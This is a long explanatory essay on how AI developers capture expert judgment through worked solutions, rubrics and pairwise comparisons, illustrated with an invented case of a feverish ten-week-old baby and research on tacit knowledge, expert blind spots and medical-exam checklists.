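# What worked solutions, rubrics and pairwise comparisons each capture of expert judgment

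## Three ways of recording an expert's judgment

Expert judgment is a trained person's ability to tell good work from bad in their field and to decide what a particular case requires. Companies that build large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now pay for it by the hour. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) described recruiters who advertise that rate to attorneys for work with no client. It also described platforms such as Mercor that place doctors, lawyers and engineers with AI developers to teach and grade models.

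Developers usually record an expert's judgment in one of three formats that a training program can use. In a demonstration, the expert writes a worked solution to a task for the model to imitate. In a rubric, the expert lists weighted criteria for scoring an answer. In a pairwise comparison, the expert reads two answers to the same task and picks the better one. The expert has to produce an answer for a demonstration, state what makes an answer good for a rubric, and only recognise the better answer for a comparison, and a person can be good at one of these and poor at another.

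### Why training needs a record

In reinforcement learning, a model produces answers, receives a score for each (the reward) and becomes more likely to give the kinds of answer that score higher. For mathematics and programming, a short program can compute the score by comparing the final number with a known result or running the code against tests. Wolfe's *Rubric-Based Rewards for RL* credits this kind of reward with much of the recent progress in reasoning models, and notes that progress has been more uneven on tasks that no program can check.

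A legal brief or a piece of medical advice has no answer key, and its outcome can be a misleading guide to its quality. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *JudgmentBench* that a strong brief can lose on bad facts while a weaker one wins because the law clearly favours its side. (This is a joint study by Stanford University, the data company Snorkel AI and Harvey, which sells legal AI.) Similarly, a patient may recover after bad medical advice. Someone who knows the field therefore has to judge which piece of work was better.

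### Tacit knowledge

Experts cannot say everything they know. Michael Polanyi wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* that "we can know more than we can tell". Tacit knowledge is what a skilled person can do or recognise but cannot fully put into words.

Polanyi's *Tacit Knowing* (1962) gives the argument in more detail. A cyclist keeps her balance through many small muscular acts. She must know how to perform them, since she stays upright, but she cannot list them. She relies on them while attending to the ride, and would ride worse if she turned her attention to them. Recognition works the same way. We can pick out a friend at a glance, even though any description of the friend's face would fit millions of people. The British police of the time built suspects' likenesses from a file of 550 facial features, but the resulting picture was still only one clue among others. Polanyi also included medical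 diagnosis. Textbooks list the symptoms of each disease, but the list is useless to a student who has not learnt to apply it at the bedside.

He thought tacit knowledge could be partly put into words. Motion studies can identify some of the acts that make up a skill, and breaking an appearance down into its signs can deepen a person's grasp of it, provided they put the signs back together afterwards. For AI training, this means that experts can write down some, but not all, of what they go by.

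Cho, Funk and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves*, tried to measure what experts leave out when they explain their own judgment. They used real tutoring conversations in which a young pupil makes a mistake in mathematics. Earlier researchers had interviewed four expert tutors and drawn up a three-step guide to how they respond. Cho and colleagues gave 320 of the conversations, with replies by novices and by experts, to the model GPT-4o and had it write its own guide from what the experts did. They then had GPT-4o reply to new mistakes using one guide or the other. On a ten-point scale, replies based on the experts' behaviour scored about 0.25 points higher than replies based on the experts' own account. Human novices who studied the behaviour-based guide came about half a point closer to expert scores than novices who studied the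 other guide.

This fits Polanyi, but it is weaker evidence than the title suggests. GPT-4o also did the scoring, and it rated the model's guided replies above those of the real experts, so some of the gain may reflect a style that model scorers rate highly. The team got consistent results with other models, but that does not rule out this explanation. The clearest gains were in how caring and human the replies sounded, while the two guides did not differ significantly on usefulness.

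### A baby with a fever at 11 pm

An invented case illustrates what an expert has to provide in each format. At 11 pm, a parent tells a chatbot that a ten-week-old baby has a temperature of 38.4 °C and is feeding less. Answer A is short and opens by saying that the baby must be seen tonight. Answer B is long. It lists warning signs, explains how to retake the temperature, and says "tonight" only in its last paragraph.

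The medicine is fairly settled. NICE, which writes clinical guidelines for the health service in England, places babies under three months with a temperature of 38 °C or higher in a high-risk group. If the first contact is remote, such as by telephone, it recommends a face-to-face assessment within two hours. Poor feeding is also a warning sign, but a less serious one. In the US, *Fever and Your Baby* advises parents to call the paediatrician immediately at this age and temperature.

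Both answers contain the right instruction, and a program that searched for the word "tonight" would pass both. They differ in where they place the instruction, which could affect whether a frightened parent reading a long message reaches it. The guideline doesn't address this, but a physician who has taken many such calls will probably have an opinion immediately.

Even the guideline allows for tacit knowledge. Its high-risk signs include "appearing ill to a healthcare professional", alongside a bulging fontanelle (the soft spot on a baby's skull) and a breathing rate above 60 a minute. Impressions of this kind can be wrong, so a perfect record of an expert's judgment would include mistakes. *A systematic review of the organizational, environmental, professional and child and family factors* behind late hospital admission reports one study in which acting on clinicians' "gut feeling" might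 have caught two of six missed cases of serious illness, but with 44 false alarms. *Value of parental concern and clinician's gut feeling* found that the feeling was of limited use in predicting serious bacterial infection, especially when it came from doctors still in training.

For a demonstration, the physician sets A and B aside and writes an answer, perhaps this one:

> A doctor needs to see your baby tonight. In a baby under three months, a temperature of 38 °C or more can mean a serious infection, even if the baby seems fairly well. Please go to the emergency department now. If your baby is hard to wake, is struggling to breathe or turns pale or blue, call an ambulance.

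The worked solution gives one good way of handling the case, complete and ready to use. It doesn't show which features make it good, and it may leave out steps the physician took without noticing, such as considering a recent vaccination, which NICE notes can cause fever at this age.

For a rubric, the physician writes a list like the following, in which each criterion is either met or not met:

| Criterion | Points |
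| --- | --- |
| Tells the parent that a clinician must see the baby tonight | +10 |
| Says so in the opening sentences | +6 |
| Gives the reason: under three months, with 38 °C or more | +4 |
| Names signs that call for an ambulance | +4 |
| Suggests waiting for another reading before seeking care | −8 |

Anyone with the list can mark A, B and every later answer to the same question. Only the second criterion catches the late "tonight" in B, and the physician has to think of that criterion in advance.

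For a comparison, the physician reads both answers and records only which one is better. That choice may reflect everything the physician noticed, including things they could not have put into words.

### How each record enters training

Models learn from demonstrations through supervised fine-tuning. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word), given the text so far. The training program steps through the physician's answer and adjusts the model to make each token more probable, given the parent's message and the answer up to that point. The model writes no answers of its own at this stage and receives no score, so training does not reward an equally good reply in different words. How well a model predicts demonstrations can differ from how well it answers. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang,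 Wu and colleagues, 2022), models became worse at predicting unseen demonstrations after one pass through the data, but further passes produced answers that people preferred.

Rubrics can supply the reward in reinforcement learning. In *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), Gunjal, Wang and colleagues at Scale AI, a company that sells expert training data, have the model in training write 16 answers to each question. A second language model, the judge, marks each answer against the rubric. It either checks each criterion separately, with the weighted share of criteria met as the reward, or considers the whole rubric and gives one mark from 1 to 10. Training then makes answers with higher marks more probable and those with lower marks less probable. A mathematics problem with a known solution is a special case, where the rubric's only criterion is "matches the correct answer". No expert needs to be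 present during training, and in this study language models, rather than experts, wrote most of the rubrics. They based each rubric's 7 to 20 criteria on trusted reference answers to the same questions.

Comparisons usually go first into a reward model, which reads a question and an answer and puts out a number. The standard way to fit one uses the Bradley-Terry model, a formula that assumes every answer has a hidden quality score *r* and that the chance of an expert choosing A over B depends on the gap between the two scores:

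P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Equal scores give even odds. A one-point lead gives A a 73% chance of being preferred, and a two-point lead gives it 88%. Adding five points to both scores doesn't change these odds, so only the difference between scores matters. Training adjusts the reward model to make the experts' actual choices as probable as possible. Reinforcement learning then uses the reward model's score as the reward, minus a penalty for drifting from the starting model. Without the penalty, the model could start producing answers unlike any in the comparisons, for which the reward model's scores are unreliable.

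Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to do without the separate reward model. The penalised problem has a known best solution: take the starting model, multiply the probability of each answer by e^(r/β), where β sets the strength of the penalty, and rescale so that the probabilities sum to one. Solving that for the reward gives

r(answer) = β · log( π(answer) / π₀(answer) ) + C

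Here π is the probability that the trained model gives to the answer, π₀ is the probability under the starting model, and C depends only on the question. Estimating C takes a lot of computation, but it cancels because the Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between two rewards for the same question. The resulting formula for the physician's choice uses only probabilities from the two language models, so a training program can fit it directly to the comparisons, without reinforcement learning. In the baby's case, each training step raises the probability of A and lowers that of B, with a larger change when the model currently ranks the two in the wrong order. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) credits the method with much simpler implementation and more stable training.

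### From demonstrations to rubrics

Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI produced InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, and set the pattern of collecting demonstrations and then comparisons. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, who were not specialists in medicine or law. It chose them with a screening test that assessed skills such as spotting harmful text. The fine-tuning data contained demonstrations for about 13,000 prompts. For another set of 33,000 prompts, contractors ranked four to nine of the model's answers at a time, so each ranking yielded 6 to 36 pairwise comparisons. Contractors agreed with each other on about 73% of choices. The final stage, reinforcement learning, used 31,000 prompts and no new human labels.

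Contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers to those of GPT-3, the model it started from, 85% of the time. Fine-tuning on demonstrations produced part of the improvement, and training on comparisons added more. Comparisons are also often easier to collect than expert demonstrations, as Rafailov and colleagues note.

Rubrics came from educational testing. In *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, a survey of their use with language models, Chen, Han and colleagues (2026) say that up to 2023 developers relied largely on overall judgments of quality, and they date the use of rubrics as a reward at scale to 2025 and 2026. The largest expert effort they cite is HealthBench, a 2025 test of medical conversations for which 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria. Gunjal and colleagues trained on part of it within months. The survey's periods simplify the history. Wolfe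 traces the same idea to earlier safety training, in which a model judged answers against a written list of principles, and thinks it can't be credited to any single paper. New work, including *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026), was still appearing in November 2026.

Yang and colleagues describe rubrics and pairwise comparisons as the dominant forms of supervision wherever automatic checks are unavailable, and they expect each to lose different parts of an expert's judgment. A rubric takes effort to write because experts must specify the dimensions of quality beforehand, but a developer can then reuse it across many answers. Comparisons may keep more of what experts recognise but cannot list, such as strategic judgment or persuasive force. However, the reasons behind them are hard to recover once a developer has merged them into a ranking or a score.

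## What a worked solution conveys, and the steps experts leave out

Of the three formats, only a worked solution gives the model a complete piece of expert work. The model can imitate everything visible in the text, including habits the expert has never noticed. The text does not directly show what the expert considered but did not write down.

### What the training program measures

Supervised fine-tuning lowers a number called the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the demonstration. For a reply consisting of the tokens y₁, y₂ and so on, written in answer to a message x, the loss is

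L = −Σ log π(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

Here π is the probability the model assigns to each token, given the message and the reply so far. For example, in the physician's reply to the parent of the feverish baby, "tonight" follows "A doctor needs to see your baby". If the model assigns "tonight" a probability of 0.9, that token adds 0.11 to the loss. A probability of 0.5 adds 0.69, and 0.01 adds 4.6.

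The formula doesn't account for how bad a wrong word would be. If the model gives "tonight" a probability of 0.9, the loss is the same whether the other 0.1 goes to "now" or to "tomorrow", although the baby could die if the reply said "tomorrow". Every token also counts equally. "Tonight" is one of about 60 words in the reply, and the model can lower its loss by improving on any of them.

The reply still shows which facts the physician mentioned, that the instruction came first, that the warning signs took up only one sentence, and that the tone was calm. A model trained on enough similar replies will put the instruction first, even if no one has stated that rule.

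The reply conveys less about the decision. The physician may have considered suggesting a telephone advice line and rejected the idea, but the reply doesn't mention it. It gives the age and temperature limits because the guideline supplies them, but it doesn't show how much less a four-month-old would have to feed before the physician gave the same advice. If the physician also answered parents whose babies were feeding slightly less, half as much and hardly at all, the answers would show roughly where the advice changes. The cases would have to be close to that point, because replies about a thriving baby and a gravely ill one would show only that the advice changes somewhere in between.

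The reasoning is missing too, unless the expert writes it down. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) explains that a model fine-tuned only on conclusions learns to give the conclusion without first generating the steps. To teach the steps, developers put reasoning before the answer in the demonstration. *Putting on the Thinking Hats* (2025), a survey, distinguishes reasoning that annotators produce as a by-product of answering from reasoning that they must deliberately put into words. The lines of a calculation are a by-product, but a physician who answers "tonight" usually leaves no comparable written record, so a developer has to ask for the reasoning.

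### How mistakes compound

Imitation becomes riskier as tasks get longer. During training, the model predicts each step from the expert's earlier steps, but when it works alone, it has to continue from its own earlier steps. After a mistake, it may be in a situation that no demonstration covers, which makes another mistake more likely. For example, a model drafting a contract might define "the seller" wrongly on page two. If every contract it learnt from had the right definition, none of them shows a lawyer noticing the error on page nine and going back to fix it.

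Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell analysed this problem in 2010 for programs that learn to act by imitation. If the learner errs with probability ε in the situations that the expert's demonstrations cover, its expected number of errors over a task of T steps can grow in proportion to εT². The expected number would be only εT if mistakes did not affect later steps.

For example, suppose a model gets 1% of steps wrong as long as it has made no mistake, and in the worst case gets every step wrong after its first one. The average number of wrong steps is then:

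| Length of task | If mistakes stay isolated | If the model never recovers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 steps | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| 100 steps | 1 | 37 |

Making the task ten times longer produces about 70 times as many wrong steps when the model can't recover. Language models probably do better than this, because their earlier training text includes people noticing and correcting errors. But polished demonstrations add little to that ability, since experts usually remove their false starts. Ross and Bagnell, with Geoffrey Gordon, proposed a remedy in 2011 in which the learner acts and the expert shows the right next step from wherever the learner has ended up. For a lawyer, this would mean repairing a model's half-finished contract instead of writing a new one.

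### Practised steps drop out of the account

Experts also leave out steps they do take. Sullivan, Ortega and colleagues (2008), in *Assessing the teaching of procedural skills*, attribute this to practice. A beginner follows a procedure by recalling facts. After years of repetition, the steps blend together and the expert performs them without conscious attention, so he or she can no longer access them when describing the task.

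The team measured the effect with three colorectal surgeons at the University of Southern California who were known as outstanding teachers. Each surgeon was recorded on video while teaching a colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a flexible camera, with instructions to think aloud and be as thorough as possible. An interviewer then went through the recordings with them and asked detailed questions about what they had done and decided, a method called cognitive task analysis. The interviews produced a list of 26 essential steps and 16 decision points, and the team checked what each surgeon had said while teaching against this list.

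| Surgeon | Steps where the surgeon said what to do | Steps where the surgeon said how to do it | Decisions described |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 61% | 50% | 43% |
| B | 46% | 30% | 25% |
| C | 50% | 26% | 38% |

The decisions included how hard one can push without causing harm and whether the patient is tolerating the procedure. A finished demonstration also tends to hide thresholds like these.

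Three surgeons from one department are a small sample, and only one analyst did the interviews. The checklist also came from the same surgeons, so any step they didn't mention even under questioning was not counted. *The use of cognitive task analysis to reveal the instructional limitations* (2014) partly addressed this problem by interviewing three additional surgeons for its master list of steps. While teaching cricothyrotomy, which opens an emergency airway through the front of the neck, three experts left out an average of 51% of the actions and 73% of the decisions, and they explained how to perform an action only 13% of the time. When interviewed, they described 44% of all the steps unprompted and 66% after detailed questions, which still left out about a third of the list.

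These findings apply more to experts' accounts of their work than to the work itself. A physician's written reasoning behind a diagnosis is an account, like a surgeon's commentary without the video, and is much more likely to have gaps than a contract clause written by a lawyer. The clause is the lawyer's actual work, so it contains the results of skills the lawyer could not explain.

### Experts misjudge what beginners find hard

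An expert who wants to be thorough has to guess which steps to spell out, and psychologists have found that expertise can make these guesses worse. In a 1999 experiment by Pamela Hinds, people estimated how long a beginner would need to learn simple tasks on a mobile phone, such as saving and deleting a voicemail. The more expert people were, the more they underestimated the time, according to OpenSesame's online description of the experiment. Other psychologists have found that explicit warnings don't reduce this kind of bias.

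In teaching, this problem is called the expert blind spot. Nathan and Petrosino (2003), in *Expert blind spot among preservice teachers*, asked 48 trainee teachers to rank six arithmetic and algebra problems by how hard pupils would find them. The problems were presented as equations, equations in words or short stories. Trainees who had studied more advanced mathematics were more likely to think that pupils must master equations before they can solve story problems, whatever subject the trainees planned to teach. But pupils' results showed that equations were the hardest of the three formats. Someone fluent in algebra sees an equation as the problem without distractions, but a pupil can often solve a story problem by trial and error.

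Lo (2006), in *Exploring the relationship between mathematics content knowledge and pedagogical content knowledge*, repeated the ranking task with 40 trainees and again found that those who knew more algebra were more likely to put equations first. Exceptions included a trainee with strong algebra who ranked the problems much as pupils would experience them. Both studies show a correlation, and neither tested experienced teachers.

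Experience seems to help. In *Expert Blind Spot in Pre-Service and In-Service Mathematics Teachers*, Hellmann and Nückles (2013) had 34 trainees and 13 working teachers solve problems and then estimate how many pupils in a class of 30 would succeed. They compared these estimates with the results of 54 pupils. On ordinary problems, trainees overestimated the success rate by 16 percentage points and working teachers by 6. The teachers' overestimate was not statistically significant in so small a group, and neither was the difference between trainees and teachers. Both groups still relied on how hard they had found the problem themselves.

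None of these experiments involved AI. A language model's gaps differ from a pupil's, and a physician who writes demonstrations may never see the model attempt the task. If contact with learners corrects experts' blind spot, showing them the model's failed attempts before they write should help them decide what to include.

### What many examples reveal together

A large collection of expert work might show what individual experts fail to mention. In the most direct test of this, a tutoring experiment by Cho and colleagues, the guide that GPT-4o inferred from experts' replies led to higher scores than the framework drawn from interviews with experts.

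The 320 conversations shown to GPT-4o came from a set of 700 with pupils in the first to fifth grades. The interview framework has three steps: infer the type of error, choose a strategy and identify the intention behind it. Each step has a list of options, and "Encourage the student" is one of ten named strategies. GPT-4o's guide has eight steps, written as instructions to the tutor, which include acknowledging the pupil's effort at the start and giving encouragement at the end.

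The team also had GPT-4o write one guide without seeing any conversations, and another from the conversations but limited to three steps. GPT-4o then used each guide to respond to 122 new mistakes. In a second experiment, 456 people with no experience of mathematics tutoring each responded to five mistakes, using one of the guides or none. GPT-4o scored the responses from both experiments out of ten.

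| Guide | GPT-4o's replies: gain over no guide | Novices' replies: points below the expert's |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | – | 0.84 |
| Interviews with expert tutors | 0.47 | 0.43 |
| GPT-4o, without conversations | 0.43 | 0.48 |
| GPT-4o, from conversations, three steps | 0.62 | 0.46 |
| GPT-4o, from conversations, free format | 0.72 | −0.09 |

Novices using the free-format guide scored about the same as the experts. The conversations clearly helped, since the guide GPT-4o wrote without them did no better than the experts' framework. Format also mattered, because when GPT-4o had to fit its findings into three steps, its guide was no longer significantly better than the experts' framework, either for its own replies or for the novices'. Part of the experts' apparent failure to explain themselves may therefore come from a framework that is awkward to follow.

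Most of the gain was in tone. Compared with the experts' framework, the free-format guide raised GPT-4o's scores by 0.45 points for caring, 0.12 for sounding human and 0.17 for usefulness, though the gain in usefulness was not statistically significant. Among novices, the difference was 0.82 points for caring and not significant for usefulness. About 60% of the novices' replies with the free-format guide opened with a phrase such as "Great job", compared with about 40% for the guide written without conversations. The expert tutors had mentioned encouragement in their interviews, so they could put this knowledge into words, but their framework didn't show how prominent encouragement should be.

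Two further tests by Cho and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o learnt more than politeness. First, they replaced the guide with general teaching tips from university and college websites. Overall scores were not significantly different, but replies based on the tips scored 0.4 to 0.6 points lower on usefulness. Second, they varied the number of conversations. Replies were uneven and scored near or below the experts' level with one to three conversations, but levelled off above it with many more. The method also needs a capable model. Claude 3 Haiku, a weaker model from 2024, did worse with a guide it had inferred than with the experts' framework.

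The scoring limits how much these results show. Eight experienced tutors rated 40 of the replies without knowing where they came from. The rank correlation between their average ratings and GPT-4o's was 0.79 for caring (1 would mean an identical order) but only 0.54 for usefulness, the quality that matters most to a pupil. The experiment didn't measure whether pupils learnt more.

I expect a large set of demonstrations to reveal what experts do routinely, and how early in a reply they do it, even when they don't stress it in an interview. The experiment supports this, but it offers little evidence that the examples revealed deeper expertise that no tutor could have stated. GPT-4o also had a novice's reply to compare with each expert's, which made the differences easier to see. An ordinary set of demonstrations doesn't include novice replies.

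*LeAct* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tries to recover reasoning from actions alone. Its experts were programs, such as game engines, that choose near-perfect moves without explaining them. The model in training writes several possible lines of reasoning for each move, and the method keeps those that make the model more likely to arrive at the expert's move. In the larger experiments, the trained model came five times closer to the expert program than the strongest rival method. The reasoning kept is useful for finding the move, but it need not match how the expert found it. Likewise, the reasons people give are not always the ones they acted on.

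### Expert-written and model-written reasoning

Developers often use another model to write the reasoning in their demonstrations. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), DeepSeek used a model to write its training data for mathematics, programming and logic. A model also wrote the answers for other tasks, such as creative writing, and people checked them. *Revisiting Complete Reasoning Traces for Post-Training* (2026) calls this approach particularly practical for smaller models, because powerful models already produce well-formed reasoning in bulk.

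Model-written reasoning can also work better than human-written solutions as training data. *The Challenge of Teaching Reasoning to LLMs Without RL or Distillation* (Du, Kisačanin and colleagues, 2025), a study led by the chip company Nvidia, compared the two. The team took 50 competition-style mathematics problems and collected one long solution to each from QwQ-32B-Preview, a model trained to reason at length. Volunteers who had competed in mathematics wrote solutions to the same problems. The team then fine-tuned another model, Qwen2.5-32B, separately on each set and tested both versions on 256 hard competition problems.

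| Training data (50 solutions) | Correct on a single attempt | Correct by majority vote of 64 attempts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model-written, right final answers | 19.3% | 33.6% |
| Model-written, wrong final answers | 21.2% | 33.6% |
| Human-written, first version | 5.5% | 15.2% |
| Human-written, fourth version | 4.5% | 13.3% |
| Human-written, fourth version, edited by a model | 7.8–10.0% | 15.6–18.0% |

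The volunteers had already written down their thinking in far more detail than a textbook would contain. For the second version, the team added labelled stages, including a "But wait..." to mark an obstacle. The third version added simple special cases, and the fourth put the steps in the order someone might discover them. None of the later versions matched the first version's single-attempt accuracy.

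People usually write up a solution after finding it, so the final account puts conclusions before the steps that led to them. The fourth version tried to fix this by rearranging the steps, but it failed. A rearranged account is still a reconstruction, and it may not restore what went through the solver's mind. Du and colleagues suggest that inconsistent style also contributed to the poor results, since several people wrote the solutions, whereas the model's style was consistent. Removing the most common phrases such as "but wait" from the model's solutions barely changed the results, so these phrases were not the main reason those solutions worked.

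The success of solutions with wrong answers suggests that the trained model was learning a way of working, such as trying an approach and checking it, more than particular facts. *Shape of Thought* (2025) similarly reports that model-written reasoning with wrong final answers could be better training data than correct human reasoning. It attributes the advantage to the text being closer to what the trained model would write itself, and supports this by showing that paraphrasing the human solutions to resemble the model's own writing improved the results. Similar writing may also have helped in the Nvidia study, where both models came from the Qwen family.

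This evidence shows that a model can struggle to learn from a small set of human-written solutions, but it is weak evidence about whether experts reason worse than models. Du and colleagues tested only mathematics, with 50 examples and a model that is weak by current standards. They remain optimistic that carefully edited human solutions could work. Results may also differ in medicine and law, because a wrong conclusion in a demonstration could teach the model a harmful habit.

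Fine-tuning on expert answers that contain only the finished text, such as the physician's reply to the parent, can cause a model that already reasons at length to lose its explicit reasoning. *Reasoning-Trace Collapse*, a 2026 paper, uses its title as the name for this problem. It tests whether excluding the missing reasoning from the training loss can prevent the problem, and compares this with having another model supply the reasoning.

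Some kinds of written reasoning seem more useful than others. *Creative Quality Alignment* (2026), on training models for creative work, recommends recording where the expert's judgment changed: the first impression, the fact that changed it and the final choice. It reports that models learn more efficiently from this than from plain description, because the text shows what the decision depended on. For the baby, the physician might write that reduced feeding alone would have justified a call in the morning, but that the baby's age and temperature made a visit necessary tonight. This includes a rejected option and the reason for rejecting it, which the finished reply leaves out.

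Expert solutions remain valuable for problems that no available model can solve, because there is no correct model-written solution to copy. In *Making Expert Reasoning Learnable with Self-Distillation*, Mendes, Park and Ritter (2026) train models on such solutions. They note that experts write for human readers and skip steps those readers can fill in, so training a model to imitate expert solutions directly works badly. In their method, the model first expands each solution into detailed reasoning in its own style, filling in the skipped steps. A second stage of training then concentrates on the expert's insights and methods. With fewer than 1,000 expert solutions, this increased by up to 31% the share of problems that Qwen models solved at least once in 128 attempts.

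## What a rubric states and what it cannot state

In a rubric, the expert names the qualities that a worked solution only displays, and puts a number on each. A quality the expert doesn't think of, or can't phrase as an item on a list, has no effect on the score.

### How experts write the criteria

OpenAI built HealthBench from 5,000 conversations about health, each with its own list of criteria, about ten on average. According to Inspect Evals' *HealthBench*, a guide to a free version of the test, the 262 physicians involved came from 60 countries. About 39% of the criteria concern completeness, 33% accuracy and only 8% the quality of communication. A physician's complaint that an answer says "tonight" too late would probably fall under communication.

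In the guide's illustrative case, a 45-year-old woman with type 2 diabetes is about to start insulin and is afraid of needles and low blood sugar. The rubric gives 5 points for explaining why doctors prescribe insulin, 7 for safety monitoring, 6 for addressing her fear of needles and 4 for telling her to consult her doctor about doses. It deducts 8 points for invented clinical information and 2 for an overly technical explanation. The sample answer earns all 22 available points, including the 6 for addressing her fear, which it gets by mentioning that modern insulin pens have very fine needles. That remark might reassure a frightened patient or make her feel brushed off, but the answer gets the same 6 points in either case.

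Scale AI, which sells expert data, took the same approach to law and finance. For *PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025), 182 professionals wrote 1,100 tasks and 19,356 criteria. The lawyers all had law degrees, and the finance contributors had a master's degree, a chartered analyst's qualification or at least six years of experience. Each professional wrote questions that they or their clients would ask, with 10 to 30 criteria per question.

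For each criterion, the expert chose one of six levels of importance, then a whole number within that level's range. "Critically important" criteria, without which an answer fails, get +8 to +10. "Important" ones get +4 to +7, and optional extras get +1 to +3. The three negative levels use the same ranges below zero, down to −10 for errors that make an answer invalid or harmful. One negative criterion penalises an answer for discussing an irrelevant section of the US tax code.

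A second expert reviewed and edited each task, and an automated check enforced the writing rules. Finally, other experts marked each criterion "agree" or "disagree" and gave a short reason. They judged 93.9% of the criteria to be well constructed, accurate and relevant.

The 93.9% figure covers only the listed criteria, because those were all the reviewers voted on. A rubric that omitted the most important point could still get 100%. The second expert had a chance to add missing criteria, but the figure doesn't measure how often some were still missing.

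### From verdicts to a score

HealthBench and PRBench both score an answer by the weighted share of criteria that a model judge marks as met:

s = Σ wᵢmᵢ / Σ₊ wᵢ

Here wᵢ is the number of points for criterion i, and mᵢ is 1 if the answer meets it and 0 if it doesn't. The denominator includes only the criteria with positive points, so a perfect answer scores 1. Penalties can bring a single answer's score below zero.

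Suppose the physician writes a shorter rubric for the feverish baby, this time without a criterion about the opening sentences:

| Criterion | Points | Answer A | Answer B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Says the baby must be seen tonight | +10 | Met | Met |
| Names warning signs | +4 | Not met | Met |
| Explains how to retake the temperature | +3 | Not met | Met |
| Advises waiting | −8 | Not met | Not met |
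| **Score** | | **10/17 = 0.59** | **17/17 = 1.00** |

B gets full marks, although the physician may well prefer A, which is short and puts the instruction first. Reinforcement learning with this rubric would push a model towards answers like B.

Adding a criterion for saying "tonight" in the opening sentences puts A ahead only if the criterion is worth more than 7 points. At +6, its value in the earlier version of this rubric, A rises to 16 out of 23, but B still wins with 17. A value above 7 would make the criterion critically important on PRBench's scale. A physician who considers the placement important but not essential can't make A win without taking points away from something that B does well.

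It is harder to make a rubric account for proportion. B gets 4 points for its warning signs whether they take up one sentence or three pages. In PRBench's finance tasks, Kimi K2 Thinking and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had similar scores, though Kimi's answers were substantially shorter. A busy client would care about that difference, but the formula doesn't include length unless an expert adds a term for it.

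The sum also counts each criterion independently of the others. Suppose answer C says that the baby must be seen tonight, but that the parent should first wait an hour and retake the temperature. It also explains how to retake it and names the warning signs. C earns 10 + 4 + 3 − 8 = 9 points, or 0.53, nearly as much as A. Most physicians would reject it outright, because the advice to wait undoes the advice to go. The explanation of how to retake a temperature earns 3 points whether it comes after "go now", where it is harmless, or before it, where it is risky.

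PRBench's rules allow no criterion to be worth less than −10 and forbid penalising the same mistake twice. In a rubric with 100 positive points, a fatal error therefore lowers the score by at most a tenth of the maximum, even though its label implies that the answer is worthless. A developer could add a rule that sets the score to zero when an answer makes a fatal error, but then a single mistaken verdict by the judge would greatly distort the score.

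### What the writing rules exclude

Akyürek and colleagues had good reasons for their rules. Someone other than the author has to be able to apply the criteria, usually a language model, and get the same result each time. But each rule also keeps something out:

| Rule | What it asks for | What it tends to exclude |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Atomic | One aspect of the answer per criterion | Qualities that depend on how the parts fit together |
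| Objective | A true-or-false question on which most readers would agree | Qualities that only a trained reader notices |
| Self-contained | All the information needed to score the answer | Knowledge the expert would apply to an answer nobody foresaw |
| No overlap, full coverage | Every aspect of a perfect answer, counted once | Qualities the expert can't separate, or recognises only on seeing them |

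If rubric criteria must be objective, a rubric could not include "appearing ill to a healthcare professional", which is one of NICE's warning signs. It also could not include "reads as if the writer has dealt with frightened parents", though a physician might consider that the main difference between two replies.

Experts can work around some of these limits. One of PRBench's sample questions asks how a bank can keep enough liquid assets during a market shock without selling other assets. Its rubric gives 7 points for stating the right order in which to use different kinds of borrowing, so a criterion can cover order when the expert knows the right one. Another criterion gives 10 points for naming all four steps that should follow an early warning. This keeps the steps together, but an answer that names three of them gets no more points than one that names none.

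Even criteria written to these rules leave room for interpretation. When two experts marked the same answers to 101 PRBench tasks, their agreement on which criteria the answers met had a Cohen's kappa of 0.59, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Model judges agreed with the experts about as well as the experts agreed with each other.

Specific criteria do help, however. Dhole (2026), in *RubricRAG*, tested how well model judges could tell good answers to HealthBench questions from bad ones. The judges used either no rubric, five general headings such as accuracy, 37 criteria that many questions share, or the physicians' criteria for the particular question. They did best with the physicians' criteria. Judges often found that good and bad answers both satisfied the general criteria, which produced ties. The contrast was easy, though, because the good answers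 came from physicians and the bad ones from a model told to satisfy criteria from unrelated questions. This shows that specific criteria can help judges spot an answer that misses the point, but A and B both address the parent's question.

### Checklists in medical examinations

Medical schools faced the same choice decades earlier. In an objective structured clinical examination (OSCE), students and junior doctors move through stations and carry out a short task at each one, such as interviewing an actor who plays a patient. Examiners can score the task with a checklist written for that station, much like a rubric with binary criteria, or with a global rating scale, on which they grade broad qualities such as how smoothly an operation flowed.

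In 1998, Regehr and colleagues compared checklists with global ratings by having 53 surgical residents perform simulated operations at eight stations. At each station, one surgeon watched and filled in a checklist and then a global rating, while a second watched and gave only a global rating. A good measure should rank residents similarly across stations and give higher scores to those with more training.

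| Scoring method | Consistency across stations (Cronbach's alpha) |
| --- | --- |
| Checklist | 0.79 |
| Global rating after a checklist | 0.89 |
| Global rating alone | 0.85 |

The checklist scores accounted for 58% of the variation in the residents' level of training. Adding the same surgeon's global rating raised this to 71%, so the surgeons had noticed something about skill that the checklist missed. The global rating scale performed about as well without a checklist as with one. An earlier study, *The risks of thoroughness* (Cunnington, Neville and Norman, 1996), was less favourable to global ratings. It scored 39 medical students with detailed checklists and 57 with one global rating per station, and found no difference in reliability. Both kinds of score correlated similarly with a multiple-choice test.

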